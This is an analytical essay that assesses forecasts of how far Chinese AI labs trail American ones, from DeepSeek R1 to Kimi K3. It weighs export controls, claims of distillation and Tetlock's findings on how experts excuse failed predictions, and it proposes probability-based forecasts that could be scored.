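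Open-model advocates also failed to foresee which companies would keep publishing weights. Mark Zuckerberg argued in July 2024 that open source was the way forward for AI, but Meta later moved towards closed models. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, moved towards open ones and cited DeepSeek as a reason.

The investors' correct prediction appeared in the State of AI Report, an annual review by the venture capital firm Air Street Capital, unrelated to OpenRouter's similarly named study. In October 2024 it predicted that an open alternative to o1 would surpass it on a range of reasoning tests. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* gives the scores that DeepSeek reported three months later. R1 beat o1 by 79.8% to 79.2% on a mathematics contest, 97.3% to 96.4% on standard mathematics problems, and 49.2% to 48.9% on fixing software bugs. Although the margins are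 tiny and o1 did better on other tests, this is the most specific correct forecast in the record, and many people would have disagreed with it. Ball recalls that when OpenAI first showed o1, many observers assumed its method was years ahead of any foreign competitor's.

### Explanations offered afterwards

People who had expected a longer American lead soon explained R1 by saying that its cost was on trend, that the chip controls had not yet had time to work, or that DeepSeek had copied American models. Even if these explanations were true, people could have been using them mainly to protect their belief in a longer lead.

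Tetlock (2002), in *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, studied how experts reacted when their forecasts seemed to fail. Some specialists had predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian over the next five years. Many of them later said they had almost been right, because the hardliners' coup of 1991 had nearly succeeded. Experts who had expected white minority rule in South Africa to continue pointed to the unlikely presence of two exceptional leaders, F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela.

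Besides saying "it almost happened", Tetlock's experts defended failed forecasts by arguing that the forecast's conditions had never been met, that something unexpected had intervened, that the event would still happen later, or that politics was too unpredictable for one failure to matter. More confident experts used these defences more, and those who relied on them heavily tended to stay just as confident. Tetlock did not treat every defence as an excuse, since each is sometimes correct. One way to identify the good ones is to check whether someone had made the argument before the event, or whether it led to a new prediction that could fail.

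**The cost was on trend.** This explanation does well on both checks. Pilz and colleagues had described the mechanism 14 months before R1, although Amodei produced his figures only after R1, and those figures made V3 look less unusual than it was. If V3 had broken with the trend, Chinese laboratories might have been expected to catch up soon, but the lags measured at major Chinese releases stayed between 4.3 and 8.5 months. The trend doesn't excuse predictions of a lag of years, because the falling cost of training was public knowledge in 2023, and a forecaster who took it seriously should have expected something like V3.

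**The controls had not yet had much effect.** This argument combines two of Tetlock's defences, that the conditions had not been met and that the predicted effect would come later. The first is well supported, because DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that Nvidia could lawfully sell to China. On the second, Ball predicted on 28 January 2025 that the gap "could widen yet again" as Nvidia's new Blackwell chips spread. They had only just begun to reach data centres.

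DeepSeek's lag did double between R1 and V4 Pro. But V4 Pro shows signs of Blackwell chip use, as does Kimi K3, which narrowed China's lag again. Defenders of the controls can correctly reply that the conditions were still not met, because Chinese companies could rent the chips abroad. But a policy can't be tested if its supporters can always point to another loophole. The November 2026 rule on rented chips removes much of this excuse. If Washington enforces it and Chinese laboratories still stay within about five months of American ones through 2027, the explanation will have failed.

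Ball also made the narrower claim that controls would limit how many people China could serve with its models. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions after K3, which supports his claim, since *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* attributes the suspension to a shortage of computing power. But people could also use DeepSeek's models through other companies' servers. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debrief 128 Days Later* found that this use of R1 and V3 grew rapidly in the months after R1's release, while traffic to DeepSeek's own website fell. The shortage of computing power seems to have held back DeepSeek's business more than the spread of its models outside China.

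The argument that R1 depended on copying remains unproven. Ball thought there was a strong chance that V3 had learned from OpenAI's outputs, because its answers often named OpenAI as its maker. DeepSeek later said that its training text included web pages with ChatGPT's answers, which would explain this equally well. The argument fits the models of 2026 better, but only in part. Epoch AI guessed that distillation can reduce the computing power needed for a good model several-fold, which is less than the leading American companies' roughly tenfold advantage in computing power. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought K3's results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*.

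Copying is also an awkward defence of the lead-based account. If copying can bring a rival within months of the leader, leads are short for the reason the fast-follower account gives. The defence works only if supporters can also show that American companies are likely to stop the copying.

Supporters of Chinese and open models also find ways to avoid a test. Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover* (2026) describes the old consensus as a Chinese lag of 6 to 18 months, then calls this the wrong comparison because what matters now is who supplies the tokens people use. Token share is a reasonable measure, but the lower end of the old range was close to the measured lag. The firm, which invests in start-ups, therefore replaced a question the consensus had answered fairly well with one that favours open models.

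The claim that scarcity made Chinese laboratories inventive is just as hard to refute. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum that the company lacked "the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had to concentrate on research and efficiency, Fortune reported. She is well placed to describe what her engineers worked on, but she cannot know what they would have achieved with ten times as many chips.

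Plain admissions of error are rare, but kdwalmsley makes one in *We were wrong about DeepSeek*. There, kdwalmsley explains the earlier forecast that DeepSeek would be so threatening that Washington would have to ban Chinese models, as it had effectively shut out Chinese electric cars, and says that the ban never came.

SemiAnalysis revised its view of R1 without such an admission. In August 2026, Cloutier and colleagues wrote that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work, but the firm's 2025 report had described rapidly growing use through other hosts. Some of that use may have had little economic value, but the 2026 claim is hard to reconcile with it.

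### Forecasts made after R1

Forecasts made after DeepSeek's January 2025 release are a better test, because everyone making them knew what DeepSeek had done. One of the earliest, implied by the sell-off of 27 January, was that cheaper models would reduce demand for chips. That forecast was wrong, and professional investors seem to have learned from it. Liu (2026), in *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?*, reports that K3 revived doubts about Silicon Valley's heavy spending, but that analysts expected demand for computing power to keep rising.

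Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicted that Chinese developers would prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, partly because Nvidia's chips had faster connections between them. Nvidia's connections were more than ten times as fast as the standard ones used with Huawei's Ascend 910C, and Huawei's newer technology still reached less than half of Nvidia's speed. The traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models from 2026 support this forecast, though Meituan's LongCat-2.0 is an exception.

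In April 2026, Epoch AI also judged that the capability gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. It based this forecast on a large difference in resources. Anthropic had spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Copying methods and distilling models would mainly help smaller laboratories catch up, and the leaders could copy them in return. Zhipu's head, Tang Jie, had said that the gap might be widening, even though saying so did not serve his company's interest.

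Three months later, K3 seemed to contradict both of them. But by December the American lead had grown again, so the forecast has not yet been disproved, and it runs until at least 2028. The word "much" in the forecast is open to interpretation. Some people would call a fall in the lead from eight and a half months to five a large narrowing, and others would call it an ordinary fluctuation.

The State of AI Report defined success more carefully. It predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the Americans on a major leaderboard, with a result due in October 2026. The laboratory had to take first place on a broad ranking, such as Arena or Artificial Analysis's index, and keep it through routine updates. A win on a narrow task would not count. K3 ranked first for designing web pages but only third on Artificial Analysis's index, so it did not meet that standard. Without these rules, supporters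 of the prediction could easily have cited the web design ranking as a success.

### SemiAnalysis and Kimi K3

The best-known failed prediction of 2026 was a passing remark in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, a SemiAnalysis report of 9 July. Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) called Chinese laboratories "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Moonshot announced K3 a week later. According to The Decoder, Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, responded to the remark by arguing that export controls and the enormous American investments in data centres rest on the assumption that computing power determines capability. In her view, a small laboratory with good judgement could reduce the computing power needed to build a frontier model, even if it could not afford to serve one.

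Whether the remark was wrong depends on the meaning of "truly". K3 still trailed by about five months on Epoch AI's index, so in a strict sense it had not reached the frontier. Dean Ball, who had since joined OpenAI, thought it matched the best public models of early 2026 at programming, which is consistent with Epoch AI's figure. But a reader of the July report would not have expected a Chinese model to score higher than Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's own tests so soon. The remark was a poor forecast either way, because it included no date, probability or measure of the frontier.

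The same report contained evidence against a simple version of its claim. SemiAnalysis expected Meta to have more computing power for AI than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of 2026. Yet Meta's Muse Spark, released in April, trailed DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 on most benchmarks. Kan and colleagues attributed this to Meta having to rebuild its research team, and said that a frontier model requires data and talent as well as chips. If so, a shortage of chips would not necessarily keep a lab behind.

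Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis and one of the report's writers, responded to K3 by saying that Moonshot's talented team and strong research had made up for much of its lack of computing power. He added that Chinese companies could easily rent chips abroad. The first explanation amounts to conceding that the remark gave too much weight to chips. The second is one of Tetlock's defences, since it implies that the condition "compute poor" had not been fully met. DePue's study supported the second explanation four months later, when it found the trace of Blackwell chips in K3's weights. By then SemiAnalysis had published the study by Cloutier and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the July report. That study found that open models were catching up faster in each period.

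Other forecasters erred in the opposite direction or may still prove right. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) cites analysts who thought K3 could narrow the gap to "weeks". K3 did so on Artificial Analysis's index, but the gap on Epoch AI's index remained much longer.

Analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable 5 until early 2027, according to Fortune, and they may turn out to have been about right. Fortune's report, published on the day of K3's launch, presented K3 as having arrived months ahead of schedule. But K3 scored 157.3 in Epoch AI's September figures, below the roughly 160 that the blogger scaling01 gives for Fable 5. The blogger's trend lines project that a Chinese model will reach 161, the estimated score of Mythos Preview, on 7 March 2027, with a range from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027.

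### Whom to trust on trends and on strategy

The record is limited because much of it concerns one company, DeepSeek, which was exceptional when it released R1 but later fell behind other Chinese laboratories. Opinion within the communities also varied more than the table suggests. Chinese officials welcomed K3 as proof of home-grown innovation, but *Kimi K3 under fire, part 3* (Li, 2026) reports that some Chinese developers and commentators were far less convinced.

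Many forecasters also had something to gain. In January 2025, as a researcher at George Mason University, Ball wrote that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks until they became capable of truly dangerous uses. In July 2026, as an OpenAI employee, he called them "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in AI. Models had become far more capable by then, which could have justified the change in his view, but the reason he gave was commercial, and The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI was under pressure from cheaper rivals.

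On technical trends, a forecaster should at least do better than a simple rule. China's lag averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025. Someone who had predicted seven months for each of the five Chinese releases of 2026 measured above would have missed by an average of only 1.2 months. The calculation based on a frozen supply of chips missed DeepSeek's lag in April 2026 by about four and a half months. Tetlock has found that political experts also struggle to beat simple extrapolation in stable periods. The rule would have failed badly if AI research had suddenly accelerated in one country, but few experts have shown that they can predict when such a break will come either.

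People who follow measurements closely have predicted well over short periods. Before Epoch AI tested K3, scaling01 would have guessed a score of 156 to 157, and the blog's community expected 158 to 159. The September figure was 157.3, between the two ranges. Longer extrapolations from the same data deserve much less trust. The projected Chinese lead on Artificial Analysis's index looked doubtful within three months, once the index became harder.

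A good record on such questions is weak evidence of good judgment about strategy. Pilz and colleagues understood why capabilities spread, but a government can't infer from that whether a seven-month lead justifies the risks of a race. No community has earned much trust on that question, because nobody has yet used a lead to win military superiority or gain years for safety work. China specialists were wrong about the lag, but they may still be the best guides to what Beijing wants and how well Chinese companies adopt AI.

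Strategists could make their next claims easier to score. For example, supporters and opponents of the new chip rule could each publish a probability that China's best model will trail by more than nine months on Epoch AI's index at the end of 2027. If they chose 60% and 20%, a lag of ten months would triple the odds in the supporters' favour, and a lag of six would double them in the opponents' favour.
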